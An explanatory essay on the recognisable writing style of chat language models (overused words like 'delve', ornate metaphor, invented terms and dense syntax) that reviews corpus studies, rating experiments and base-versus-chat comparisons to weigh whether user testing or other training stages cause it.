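# Why language models use invented terms and ornate wording, and whether user testing explains it

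## What the style is and how a chat model gets its way of writing

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Developers build them from large language models, which learn to write by predicting text. Many readers complain that the answers share a recognisable style that repeats the same few words, uses metaphors where a plain statement would do, and explains technical subjects with terms that no textbook contains. Some users of Anthropic's Claude call its version of the style "Claudish". One explanation is that companies tested different wordings on their users and kept the ones users liked. Others attribute the style to stages of training in which no user, and sometimes no person at all, judges the wording.

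The following passage is an invented imitation of the style. It explains why an online shop sometimes charges an out-of-date price.

> It's crucial to delve into what checkout actually believes. The cache is a witness with a ten-minute memory, swearing to prices the database has already disowned. Shrinking the timeout only narrows the lie window. The robust fix is a write-through honesty gate: price update cache refresh failures surface before checkout speaks.

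In plain words:

> The shop's website copies prices from its database into a cache, a temporary store that the checkout page can read quickly. The page uses each copy for ten minutes. If the shop changes a price in that time, customers still pay the old one. A shorter limit would make the error less common. To prevent it, the program should write every new price to the database and the cache together, and should report any failure before anyone pays.

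The plain version is about 50% longer. Four things together make the shorter one harder to read, and they may well have different causes.

"Crucial", "delve" and "robust" are stock words, meaning existing words or phrases that models use far more often than people do. Any reader understands them, and a single "crucial" doesn't reveal who wrote a text, so the overuse shows only in counts. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a count by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. In the articles by Opus 5.5, a Claude model that Anthropic released in September 2026, 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns were at least twice as common as in the human articles.

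Ornate phrasing uses metaphor, personification or flourish in place of a direct statement, as in the example of the cache that swears like a witness. Anthropic calls this "mannered prose" in its advice to developers, *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, and gives the example of "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". It objects partly because metaphors can make a statement less accurate by adding connotations the writer did not choose. *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, lists sentences by the model Claude Fable 5 beside literal translations. One of them, "The files argue back, the talk doesn't", means that written files can contradict a live discussion. The examples come from one user's conversations, so they illustrate the habit but don't show how common it is.

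"Lie window" and "honesty gate" are coinages. A coinage is a word or compound that the model makes up, or an ordinary word that it gives a private technical sense, usually without defining it. "Write-through" may look just as odd to an outsider, but it is an established computing term that a reader can look up. *When Students Write with AI* (Yang and Lin, 2026) gives real cases from power electronics students who wrote with AI help. One research paper described its method as a "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop", meaning an engineering design workflow. An undergraduate thesis referred to "ZVS reliability". ZVS is zero-voltage switching, a condition that a converter's switches meet at particular moments, while reliability is the ability of equipment to keep working over time. The compound sounds like a quantity that someone could look up or measure, but engineers do not commonly use it.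 Another paper gave an everyday word a private sense when it wrote that checks "expose a boundary", without saying what the boundary limits.

Dense syntax is grammar that packs a lot of meaning into few words. In "price update cache refresh failures", the reader has to work out how five nouns in a row relate to each other. "Prices the database has already disowned" leaves out an optional "that". Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, count both constructions in the output of recent models, along with nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and long distances between words that belong together. They also count lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, such as "this asymmetry bites". That phrase is both ornate and dense, because it is a metaphor and is shorter than "this asymmetry causes a problem".

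A model can improve on one of the four features and get worse on another. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but its prose is in some cases denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. This is the maker's own description and includes no figures, but it is a reason not to expect a single cause for the whole style.

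### Who judges the wording at each stage

A chat model is first trained to predict text. The program works through a very large collection of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the program so that the token that really follows becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Nobody judges its wording at this stage, and it learns from whatever people wrote, so a habit can enter through the choice of texts. Sean Goedecke, in a blog post on why models use so many em-dashes, thinks it plausible that the habit came from digitised books; *Moby-Dick* alone contains 1,728 em-dashes. Goedecke rejects the idea that dashes suit the prediction method itself, partly because GPT-3.5, an earlier model from OpenAI, did not overuse them. The same test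 applies to invented terms and metaphors, since older chat models should have written that way too if prediction itself were the cause.

Developers then train the base model on example questions with good replies. The model still learns by predicting text, but whoever wrote or selected the replies sets the standard for its wording. That may be a person or another model. When it is another model, developers call the process distillation, and one company's product can pick up the style of another's without any user having asked for it. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) says that Kimi K3 sounds like Claude and describes it as partly distilled from Claude.

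The next stage is preference tuning, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same question and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Many developers first use the choices to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a judge would prefer and supplies the score for training. The judge can be a paid rater, a user of the product, or an AI judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers. All of them choose between whole answers, so each choice combines their opinion of the wording with their opinion of the accuracy, length, tone and layout.

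*Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert's appendix to a textbook on preference tuning, prints answers to the same question from two versions of Tülu 3, an open family of models. The version trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of ordinary prose. The version that had also gone through preference tuning gave much the same information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings, even though the tuning method included a control on length. This shows that preference tuning can change how a model writes. But neither answer relies on invented terms or showy metaphors, so the example is not evidence that preference tuning produces them.

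In training with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores the result, for example by running tests on the model's code or comparing its answer with a known number. The check doesn't score the wording, so a term like "honesty gate" in the explanation doesn't lower the score as long as the code runs. Clark and colleagues suspect that this lack of scrutiny, together with a pressure to save words, pushes models towards dense syntax. They tested the idea on a small model by deducting points for length.

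*Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, relays a related account from Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude. Kernion said that models after Opus 4.6 were trained more on mathematics and code, and were also trained heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models. In his account, rewards differ in whether they favour what models understand or what people understand. If Kernion is right, those explanations were assessed, but their audience was a language model with far more working memory than a human reader.

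The last stage needs no training. The company writes instructions, called the system prompt, that the model receives before the user's first message. Staff test the effect of these instructions, but the tests can miss problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a length limit that the company added to Claude Code, its programming tool, on April 16, 2026. The limit was 25 words between one action and the next, and 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. Outsiders can partly check whether a company asked for a style in the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes present and past system prompts for its consumer apps, though not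 for Claude Code.

Some invented terms may arise during a single task, with no judge involved at any stage. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after a long task with many steps, the model can write text that is hard to follow and refers to reasoning the user never saw. The company suggests telling the model that "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs" and instructing it to drop hyphenated compounds and any labels it made up earlier. On this account, a label such as "lie window" starts as a working note and becomes a problem when the model uses it, undefined, in a message for someone else.

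### What different kinds of user testing can show

People who say that a company "tested the style on users" may mean one of several procedures, which differ in what they can show about a word or a metaphor.

Paid raters compare answers during development, and developers can use their choices directly in preference tuning. The raters' reasons are usually not recorded. Lambert observes that long answers can feel more thorough or more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, so raters might choose an answer full of impressive compounds only because it is long. To find out whether raters like the compounds, an experimenter would have to show them two answers that differ only in the compounds.

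Thumbs-up buttons collect reactions from real users asking their own questions. But each user sees only one answer, so a thumbs-up cannot show that the user would have liked a plainer version less, and many users may never click. Written complaints are more detailed. When users noticed that Claude Code had got worse in the spring of 2026, their reports helped Anthropic trace the causes, although the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

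In a live test, or A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of the model and compares their reactions. If users are assigned at random, a difference in ratings or return visits is an effect of everything that changed between the versions, and wording may be a small part of that. A short trial can also miss reactions that build up slowly. In a comment quoted by Fortune, Vox writer Kelsey Piper guessed that flattering answers from ChatGPT win side-by-side comparisons but that users come to hate them once they are everywhere. Users could also tire of metaphors they liked at first.

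In a blind comparison, people choose between texts without knowing who or what wrote them, so brand names can't influence the choice. On Arena, the best-known public site for such comparisons, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes show what a large, self-selected public prefers at first reading, but little about why. Lambert reports that average users on Arena often like longer, more complete answers, but also that Meta's Llama 3 models are thought to have scored so well there because they were more succinct and clever than their rivals. Both can be true, because people vote on whole answers, which differ in several qualities at once.

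None of these procedures tests whether anybody understood the text. Testing that requires readers to answer questions about it or use it to carry out a task, or at least to have their reading time measured. A comprehension test could show that "honesty gate" leaves programmers unsure what to build, even if the same programmers had voted for the answer that contained it. Studies of the style often use substitutes for such tests. Clark and colleagues infer difficulty from constructions that slowed or confused readers in earlier experiments. Yang and Lin apply the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses only the length of words and sentences and gives easier texts higher scores. Three AI-assisted student texts scored between 16.1 and 22.3, and three expert papers from before generative AI scored between 38.1 and 45.7. Six texts are a small sample, and the formula doesn't measure whether readers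 know what a term means, so it counts "lie window" as easy because both words are short.

User testing explains the style only if three conditions hold. Users must prefer the stylistic feature itself when the content is held equal. That preference must enter training through raters' choices, a reward model built on them, or some other documented route. The feature must then become more frequent after the training that used the preference. A rise in frequency alone would fit several other causes equally well, including example answers copied from another model and rewards that ignore wording. If an AI judge supplied the preferences, preference tuning may have caused the style without users having chosen it, unless someone has shown that the judge's preferences match theirs.

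cmart doubts that the first condition holds. Authors have had reasons to write in whatever way readers find compelling for centuries, the argument goes, and the written record did not drift towards Claude's manner. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but people who buy books and people who glance at two answers on a screen are making different choices, and a phrase could win the quick comparison while losing readers over a whole chapter. Only a comparison with the content held equal can settle it, and it has to be run separately for stock words, ornate phrasing, coinages and dense syntax, since readers may like one of them and dislike the rest.

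## "Delve": the overused words in scientific abstracts

Stock words are the easiest of the four features to study, because anyone with enough text can count them. Much of the evidence comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research, which gains more than a million abstracts a year. Abstracts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, show how scientists wrote without it.

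Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the COVID pandemic. Statisticians estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues made the same comparison for words, using 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, skipping 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. For words in decline, they assumed the share would stay level, which made it harder for a word to count as overused.

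"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, "underscores" in almost 14 times as many and "showcasing" in almost 11 times as many. Words that were already common cannot increase by such large multiples, but their increases affected more abstracts. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

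A word's use can rise suddenly without chatbots, as when "zika" reached 40 times its expected frequency in 2017. So the team sorted the 900 words that had surged in any year since 2013 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without looking at the year each word surged. Almost all the words that surged in the pandemic years were content words. In 2024, 379 of the 454 surging words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. Discoveries in biology don't explain a rise in style words such as "delves".

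The team calculated from these words that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model. They counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a chosen set and subtracted the number they expected without language models. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%.

The true figure was probably much higher, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the older trend predicted 33%. That 17-point gap misses the third of model-edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Dividing 17 by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a better minimum for the share edited by a model, 25%. With the most informative set of words, the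 same calculation gives 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers for that month. These estimates depend on projecting human habits three years ahead, and those habits may have changed. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research in which several of the same words also became more common in conversational podcasts, which are unlikely to have been scripted by a chatbot.

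These numbers are weak evidence that scientists like the words, because an author who publishes "delves" may not have chosen it, only left it in. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of about 5% in the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% in China, South Korea and Taiwan. They suggest that native English speakers may use chatbots just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. If so, part of the national difference reflects how confidently people edit English.

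One abstract they quote mentions "the enzymatic labyrinth governing its flux", so ornate phrasing can appear alongside the overused words. Their method only counts words, though, so it doesn't measure metaphor.

### Twenty-one words and their possible causes

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) set out to identify words that had become more common because of chatbots and to explain the increase. In 26.7 million PubMed abstracts, they found about 7,300 words that were significantly more frequent in 2024 than in 2020. They worked down from the largest increases, discarding words whose increase had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had a list of 50.

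Some of those words could still have become more common for reasons nobody had noticed. So the researchers took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, then write a new abstract from the summary. They kept a word only if ChatGPT used it significantly more than the human authors had. This removed "mash", whose use in PubMed had increased tenfold. Twenty-one words remained, counting "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately.

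The table gives occurrences per million words for five of them. The last two columns come from abstracts that two OpenAI models wrote for the study.

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, early 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183.2 | 23.0 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163.0 | 316.1 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60.4 | 1,048.9 |
| groundbreaking | 0.9 | 3.8 | 38.9 | 17.6 |
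| boasts | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o-mini, the newer model, used "delves" far less and "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward could not tell why. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have reacted to the overuse. Their own method may also be responsible, because GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote. Whatever the cause, an explanation that fits only "delve" would leave out most of the overused words.

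The researchers considered several causes, which could act together. The simplest is that ChatGPT uses these words as often as they appeared in its training text. OpenAI has not published that text, so the researchers checked likely sources, including PubMed, preprint abstracts, a collection of mostly news, and Wikipedia. "Delves" never exceeded 3.2 per million in any of them, compared with 183 in ChatGPT's abstracts. However, "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were each more common in one of the collections than in ChatGPT's output. For most of the list, it seems unlikely that ChatGPT simply copied the frequencies in its training text. The example answers used to train ChatGPT to act as an assistant are also secret, so outsiders cannot count the words in them.

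The overuse might also come from the model's architecture (its internal design) or from an algorithm such as the one that cuts text into tokens. To test this, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share a design. They used both versions to calculate per-word entropy, which they treat as a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, for the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones. With the base version, entropy was almost the same for human abstracts (1.62) and ChatGPT's (1.63). With the chat version, it was 1.05 for human abstracts and 0.89 for ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were more expected.

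Since the design had not changed, it probably was not the main cause. But the chat version had gone through both fine-tuning on example answers and preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The score also covers all the grammar and phrasing of the abstracts, not just the 21 words. In Llama 3, the chat version's scores for human and ChatGPT abstracts were nearly equal, at 1.174 and 1.165. Florida State University's news article about the research, *Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?*, quotes Ward as concluding that the result "suggests that human preference data is a source" of the word choices. The paper itself is more cautious and names fine-tuning and human feedback together as possible contributors.

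Juzek and Ward did not separately test whether asking for scientific writing causes models to use the overused words. They instead studied human feedback, which they could imitate in an experiment.

### A first test with raters

The researchers recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of short abstracts of the same paper, both written by ChatGPT. For 30 of the pairs, it had been told to use some of the 21 words in one version and none in the other. In half of those pairs, one version had "delve" or one of its forms in the opening sentence. For example, one abstract began "This study delves into the impacts of", and its partner began "This study explores the impact of". As a baseline, participants also saw pairs in which neither version had any of the words.

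After removing careless and very fast responses, the researchers had 607 ratings of the 30 pairs, about 20 for each. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the overused words, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the pairs that opened with "delve", they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time, a result that chance would produce in roughly one experiment in 40. In the other pairs, they leaned towards the overused words by less than two percentage points, which is no evidence of a preference.

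The only direct test of "delve" found that raters disliked it. Juzek and Ward suspect that their participants, who were mostly young and probably interested in technology, had heard that the word is a sign of ChatGPT's writing. If so, their dislike doesn't show what raters thought of the word in 2022, before it became notorious.

The authors point out another weakness in the test. If nothing in a paper exceeds anything else, forcing "surpasses" into its abstract makes the abstract worse, and a participant who rejects it may be objecting to the misuse rather than to the word itself. The plainer versions also contained stock words. The one paired with the "delves" abstract refers to a "crucial role", and "crucial" is one of the ten common marker words that Kobak and colleagues used.

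### The follow-up with 400 raters

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, changed the design so that nobody had to force words into a text. They first looked for words that the chat version of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, uses more often than the base version. They cut 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had each version continue from the first half, which produced more than 2 million words per version.

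"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the chat version, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and all but one of them were also more common there than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list included 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of chatbots. It also included a few words by accident, such as "radar", which the chat model had picked up from the subject matter of a few abstracts.

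Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the most plausible reason for the change, because none of the other differences between the versions is known to be linked to word overuse. Later evidence makes this less certain. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked the open model OLMo 3.1 to "pick a word" about 200 times after each stage of its training. The base model never answered "serendipity". After fine-tuning on example answers, "serendipity" was the most common reply, at 14%. Preference tuning then cut it to 7%, and further training to 2%. Picking a word on request is a different task from writing an abstract, but here the model came to favour the word before preference tuning began, and it did so by training on example answers in which the word was rare.

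For the rating experiment, the researchers needed pairs of texts that differed in vocabulary and little else. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the chat version of Llama write 500 abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept those of 90 to 110 words. Because of the backlash against "delve", they also removed any that contained one of the 21 words from the first study. This left 8,710 abstracts.

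The researchers then scored each abstract by adding up every word's percentage increase from the base version to the chat version, divided by 1,000. "Revolutionize", which had increased by 1,160%, added 1.16 points, while "of", which had increased by 2%, added almost nothing. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest, and they used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

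They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often hire raters there. About 90% were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each person was asked to judge 20 of the pairs and complete a few checks on attention and English. Nearly half the participants failed the checks, left too early or answered too quickly to have read the text. The analysis used 4,039 ratings, about 135 for each pair.

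Participants chose the version with more of the suspected words 52.4% of the time. If every rating were independent, chance alone would produce a result this far from 50% in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments.

The ratings were not fully independent, however, because each participant gave many ratings and there were only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also report a model that allows for this, but its significance test compares the 52.4% with zero rather than with the 50% expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%, below the usual threshold for significance. The ratings of these 30 pairs do lean towards the overused words, but the evidence that other abstracts would give the same result is weaker than the headline test suggests.

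A single use of "nuanced", the word that had risen most, added 8.3 points to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring versions. Yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs, so if anything they avoided the word. The researchers suggest that it had become conspicuous in the same way as "delve", but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and call for more tests.

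The experiment also did not include any training. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as frequent between the two versions of Llama, and the idea is that training can amplify a slight preference into an increase that large. This is reasonable, because Juzek and Ward cite work in which small differences in raters' taste for bold type and emojis had large effects on a model. Confirming it for words would require tuning a model on choices like those in the experiment and counting how often it uses the preferred words.

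### Did "delve" come from African annotators?

In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerian writers objected that they had always used the word, the Nigerian news site Pulse reported. The same month, in a Guardian newsletter that AOL republished as *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Alex Hern argued that AI companies hire workers in Africa to rate answers and write examples, that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American, and that these workers passed it on to ChatGPT. Hern gave no figures for Nigerian usage, and the only worker in the article was a content moderator in Kenya. The magazine essay *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (December 2025) reported that some people accepted a Nigerian origin, but it said the word spread through text on the internet rather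 than through hired workers.

To support the claim, a researcher would need evidence that Nigerians use "delve" more, that Nigerians worked on the model in question, and that their work raised the frequency of the word.

Juzek and Ward checked the first part in the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable text collections from different countries. They did not find their 21 words especially common in any variety of English. Most of the national collections have only about a million words, which is very little for measuring how often a rare verb is used.

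Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian as in American English. But the Nigerian figure is based on only five occurrences in 400,000 words, and a single essay could contain that many. The American figure is based on 22 in 7 million.

Chooi also tried to test the workers' influence. In March 2024 the data company Scale AI closed its platform Remotasks to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 before the closure and Llama 3.1 four months after it, so Nigerians could have worked on Llama 2 but probably not on Llama 3.1. Meta has not said whether it used Remotasks for either model, but Chooi considers it highly likely, partly because Meta later bought 49% of Scale AI.

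Chooi measured how far each model's writing was from Nigerian and American English by comparing the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring words. The distance is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. Chat training raised Llama 2's distance from 0.691 to 0.695 for Nigerian English and from 0.706 to 0.713 for American. The paper describes this as moving towards Nigerian English because the distance from Nigerian English grew less. Llama 3.1 moved further from Nigerian English than from American. The chat version of Llama 2 tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's", and Chooi notes that Nigerian English favours the formal version.

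That is some evidence that raters' habits can affect a model's style, but the shift is tiny, and the two models may also have learned from different example answers. Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve" itself because the counts are so small. The chat version of Llama 2 used it 7 times in about 224,000 word pairs, and Llama 3.1, which had supposedly lost its Nigerian workers, used it 12 times in about 244,000.

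The rating experiments do not show that Nigerian raters prefer "delve", and nobody else has shown it yet. The participants who judged the word were Indian, and they disliked it. Most participants in the follow-up were African, but the researchers had removed every text containing "delve" before it began.

Several websites nevertheless present the matter as settled. AI Smells' *Delve and Vocab Tics*, a guide to signs of machine writing, states that annotators in Kenya and Nigeria "rated outputs containing 'delve' as high quality". It credits "Tom Juzek and Jeremy Ward" with tracing the connection in December 2024. The second author is Zina Ward, and she and Juzek reported in their paper that month that their analysis "does not support this hypothesis". In their 2025 paper, they repeat that follow-up work has not substantiated it.

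Nigerian English also does not easily explain the wider pattern. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had an OpenAI model complete news sentences and compared the results with the real endings. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. This does not rule out an English source, because a model might carry a habit from English into other languages, but the habit of telling readers that something matters is much broader than Nigerian vocabulary.

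### Raters and readers may want different words

Juzek and Ward's more useful point is that the people who compare answers for AI companies are often young workers in poorer countries. Published criticism of "delve" has come mainly from richer countries. If the raters and the critics differ in taste, preference tuning can work as intended and still produce text that many users dislike.

Raters may differ from other readers because of their age. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and younger people tend to lead such changes, so the raters may have taken to them sooner than other readers. The job may also matter. A person who has to judge an unfamiliar text quickly may treat a word like "intricate" as a sign of careful work, because checking the content would take much longer. The same person might find the word tiresome when reading for their own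 purposes. The researchers paid their participants about $15 an hour, while Reuters Institute reports that some real raters earn under $2, so the experiment probably understates the pressure to hurry.

The follow-up cannot distinguish between these explanations because all its participants came from similar countries and did the same task. More important, it had no comparison group of ordinary users. Complaints on social media show that some readers dislike the words, but not how many, and nobody gave the 30 pairs to people who had asked a chatbot for an abstract and planned to use it. A gap between raters and users is therefore plausible, but only the raters' preferences have been measured, and the evidence for those is weak.

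Word preferences also change. Holzwarth and colleagues note that some writers now avoid words they associate with chatbots, and Juzek points to research in which famous markers declined after public attention while less famous ones kept rising. A company that removed "delve" in response to complaints would satisfy the people who complained, but might not notice that its model also overuses "underscores".

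### Why the evidence stops at existing words

This case shows that models use stock words far more than people do, and that much of the excess appears somewhere between the base model and the chat model. Raters' preferences may be part of the reason. Extending that explanation to the rest of the style requires inference. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on sentences that correct themselves for emphasis, accurately reports that Juzek and Ward's first study left the role of human feedback open. It then argues that if preference tuning can make individual words more common, it can do the same for a whole construction, and it presents this as an inference. Applying the explanation to invented terms requires an even larger inference.

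The counting methods cannot detect invented terms. Kobak and colleagues analysed single words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024. A term like "honesty gate", which a model makes up for one explanation, would never be that common, and the program would count "honesty" and "gate" separately anyway. An ordinary word with a private meaning is just as hard to find, because the program counts "boundary" the same way whether or not the reader can tell what it limits.

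The two rating experiments do not cover invented terms either. If hurried raters use "intricate" as a shortcut for judging quality, it is because they have seen it before in serious writing. They won't have seen an unfamiliar compound there, so it might impress them by sounding technical, or it might put them off.

Training would also have to encourage invented terms in a different way from overused words. It can make "underscores" more frequent just by raising the probability of that one word in many contexts. Invented terms change with the subject, so rewarding "honesty gate" in an answer about a shop's prices would do little to encourage them in an answer about power converters unless the model had learned the general practice of inventing names.

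## The same models before and after chat training

The text a model first learns from is an obvious possible source of its style. If heavy use of "tapestry" or abstract nouns came from that text, a base model, which has learned from nothing else, should show it too. OpenAI does not release the base versions of its recent models, but Meta published Llama 3 both before and after chat training.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) used the Llama versions to compare grammar as well as vocabulary. The team collected 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and had each one write the next 500 words. They compared the results with the human author's second passage, so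 every model's text had a human counterpart on the same subject and in the same genre. They built another collection in the same way from a standard corpus of American English. After removing every text that any model had refused or answered too briefly, they had 8,290 sets of passages from one collection and 9,615 from the other.

Four of the six models were base and chat versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are publicly available only as chat models.

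A program then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to tell kinds of writing apart. One is the nominalisation, a noun formed from a verb or adjective with an ending such as "-tion" or "-ness". "The council decided to expand the port" has none, and "the council's decision on the expansion of the port" has two. Another is the present participial clause, a clause built around an "-ing" verb. GPT-4o used two in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

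The table lists some of the largest differences in the first collection. The model columns show each rate as a percentage of the human rate, and the Llama figures are for the larger model.

| Feature | Example | People, per 1,000 words | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 chat | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "evading heavy blows" | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| "That" as subject of a relative clause | "the dog that bit me" | 2.1 | 68% | 173% | 263% |
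| Nominalisation | "development" | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Paired words or phrases | "nouns and verbs" | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| Passive with no agent | "the model was fitted" | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |
| "Because" | | 1.5 | 105% | 38% | 20% |

The base model stays near the human rate on all but one of these, while the chat version moves away from it on nearly all, usually in the same direction as GPT-4o. The larger Llama was no closer to human writing than the smaller one, so increasing a model's size doesn't seem to close the gap. The shortage of "because" may be connected with the surplus of participles. In "the shop cut its prices, attracting new customers", the reader has to infer how the two events are connected.

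Vocabulary also changed. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers did, and "tapestry" 155 times as often. The larger Llama's chat version most overused "unease" (63 times as often) and "palpable" (47 times as often). The base models' most overused words were largely accidents. The smaller one overused "Deborah", mainly because it had repeated the name 308 times in one document.

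These results cover stock words and part of what makes prose dense, but not coinages or metaphor, which Biber's features don't include. The density also differs from the kind that Clark and colleagues found in 2026. People often leave out "that" in sentences such as "I think he went". The larger Llama base model did so 1.5 times as often as the human authors, and GPT-4o only two thirds as often. The chat models of 2024 packed their sentences with abstract nouns, but by this measure they kept small words more often than people did.

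### How human is a base model?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), by contrast, found that base models write very differently from people. It compared 13 models, base and chat, with human text on 24 features. Every model differed widely from the human text, on an average of 19.9 features, and chat models were no closer to it than base models. The models began sentences with "However" more than four times as often as people did. They used less than a fifth as many em-dashes, although the usual complaint is that models use too many.

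Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a difference. In that comparison, a feature diverges once it is more than 10% away from the human rate, so 115% of the human rate counts the same as 500%. By that standard, Llama's larger base model diverges on more than half of the features Reinhart and colleagues counted. It used about 30% more contractions and direct questions, and 27% more first-person pronouns, than the human authors. So base models have habits of their own, but these make the text chattier. GPT-4o used all three features far less than people did.

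In the Llama comparison, some of the gap between the base and chat models could come from the difference between continuing a text and answering a request. The base models received only the human passage and continued it, while the chat models were told to continue it for exactly 500 words in the same style, tone and diction.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) calculates the average difference between a chat model's internal activity and its base version's, then removes that component while the chat model writes, without retraining it. In tests on 11 chat models, six programs that detect machine writing then flagged most of the models' texts less often. For several models, one detector's rate fell by more than 90 percentage points. This is good evidence that chat training adds much of what detectors recognise. It doesn't show which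 words or constructions those are, because detectors score each text as a whole.

The style is also hard to remove by asking. The chat models in the Llama study used it despite explicit instructions to match the human author. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models making only minimal edits to essays still raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising essays typically changed the share of any class of word by less than 5%. A user who wants a light edit has not asked for these changes, even if other users may have preferred them during training.

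Reinhart and colleagues attribute the style to human preferences in "instruction tuning", whether the effect was deliberate or a side effect of other goals. But that term covers both training on example answers and preference tuning, and neither their experiment nor Juzek and Ward's can separate the effects of the two.

### Example answers are training data too

A base model that matches human averages may still have learned the style as one of many. It can continue a sermon, a patent or a perfume advertisement in the appropriate style, and later training can make one of those styles the default. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the tendency to use em-dashes to the original training text, and the strength of that tendency to later training. Its main evidence is that models from different companies use em-dashes at very different rates, and Llama uses none, although the companies train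 on similar text.

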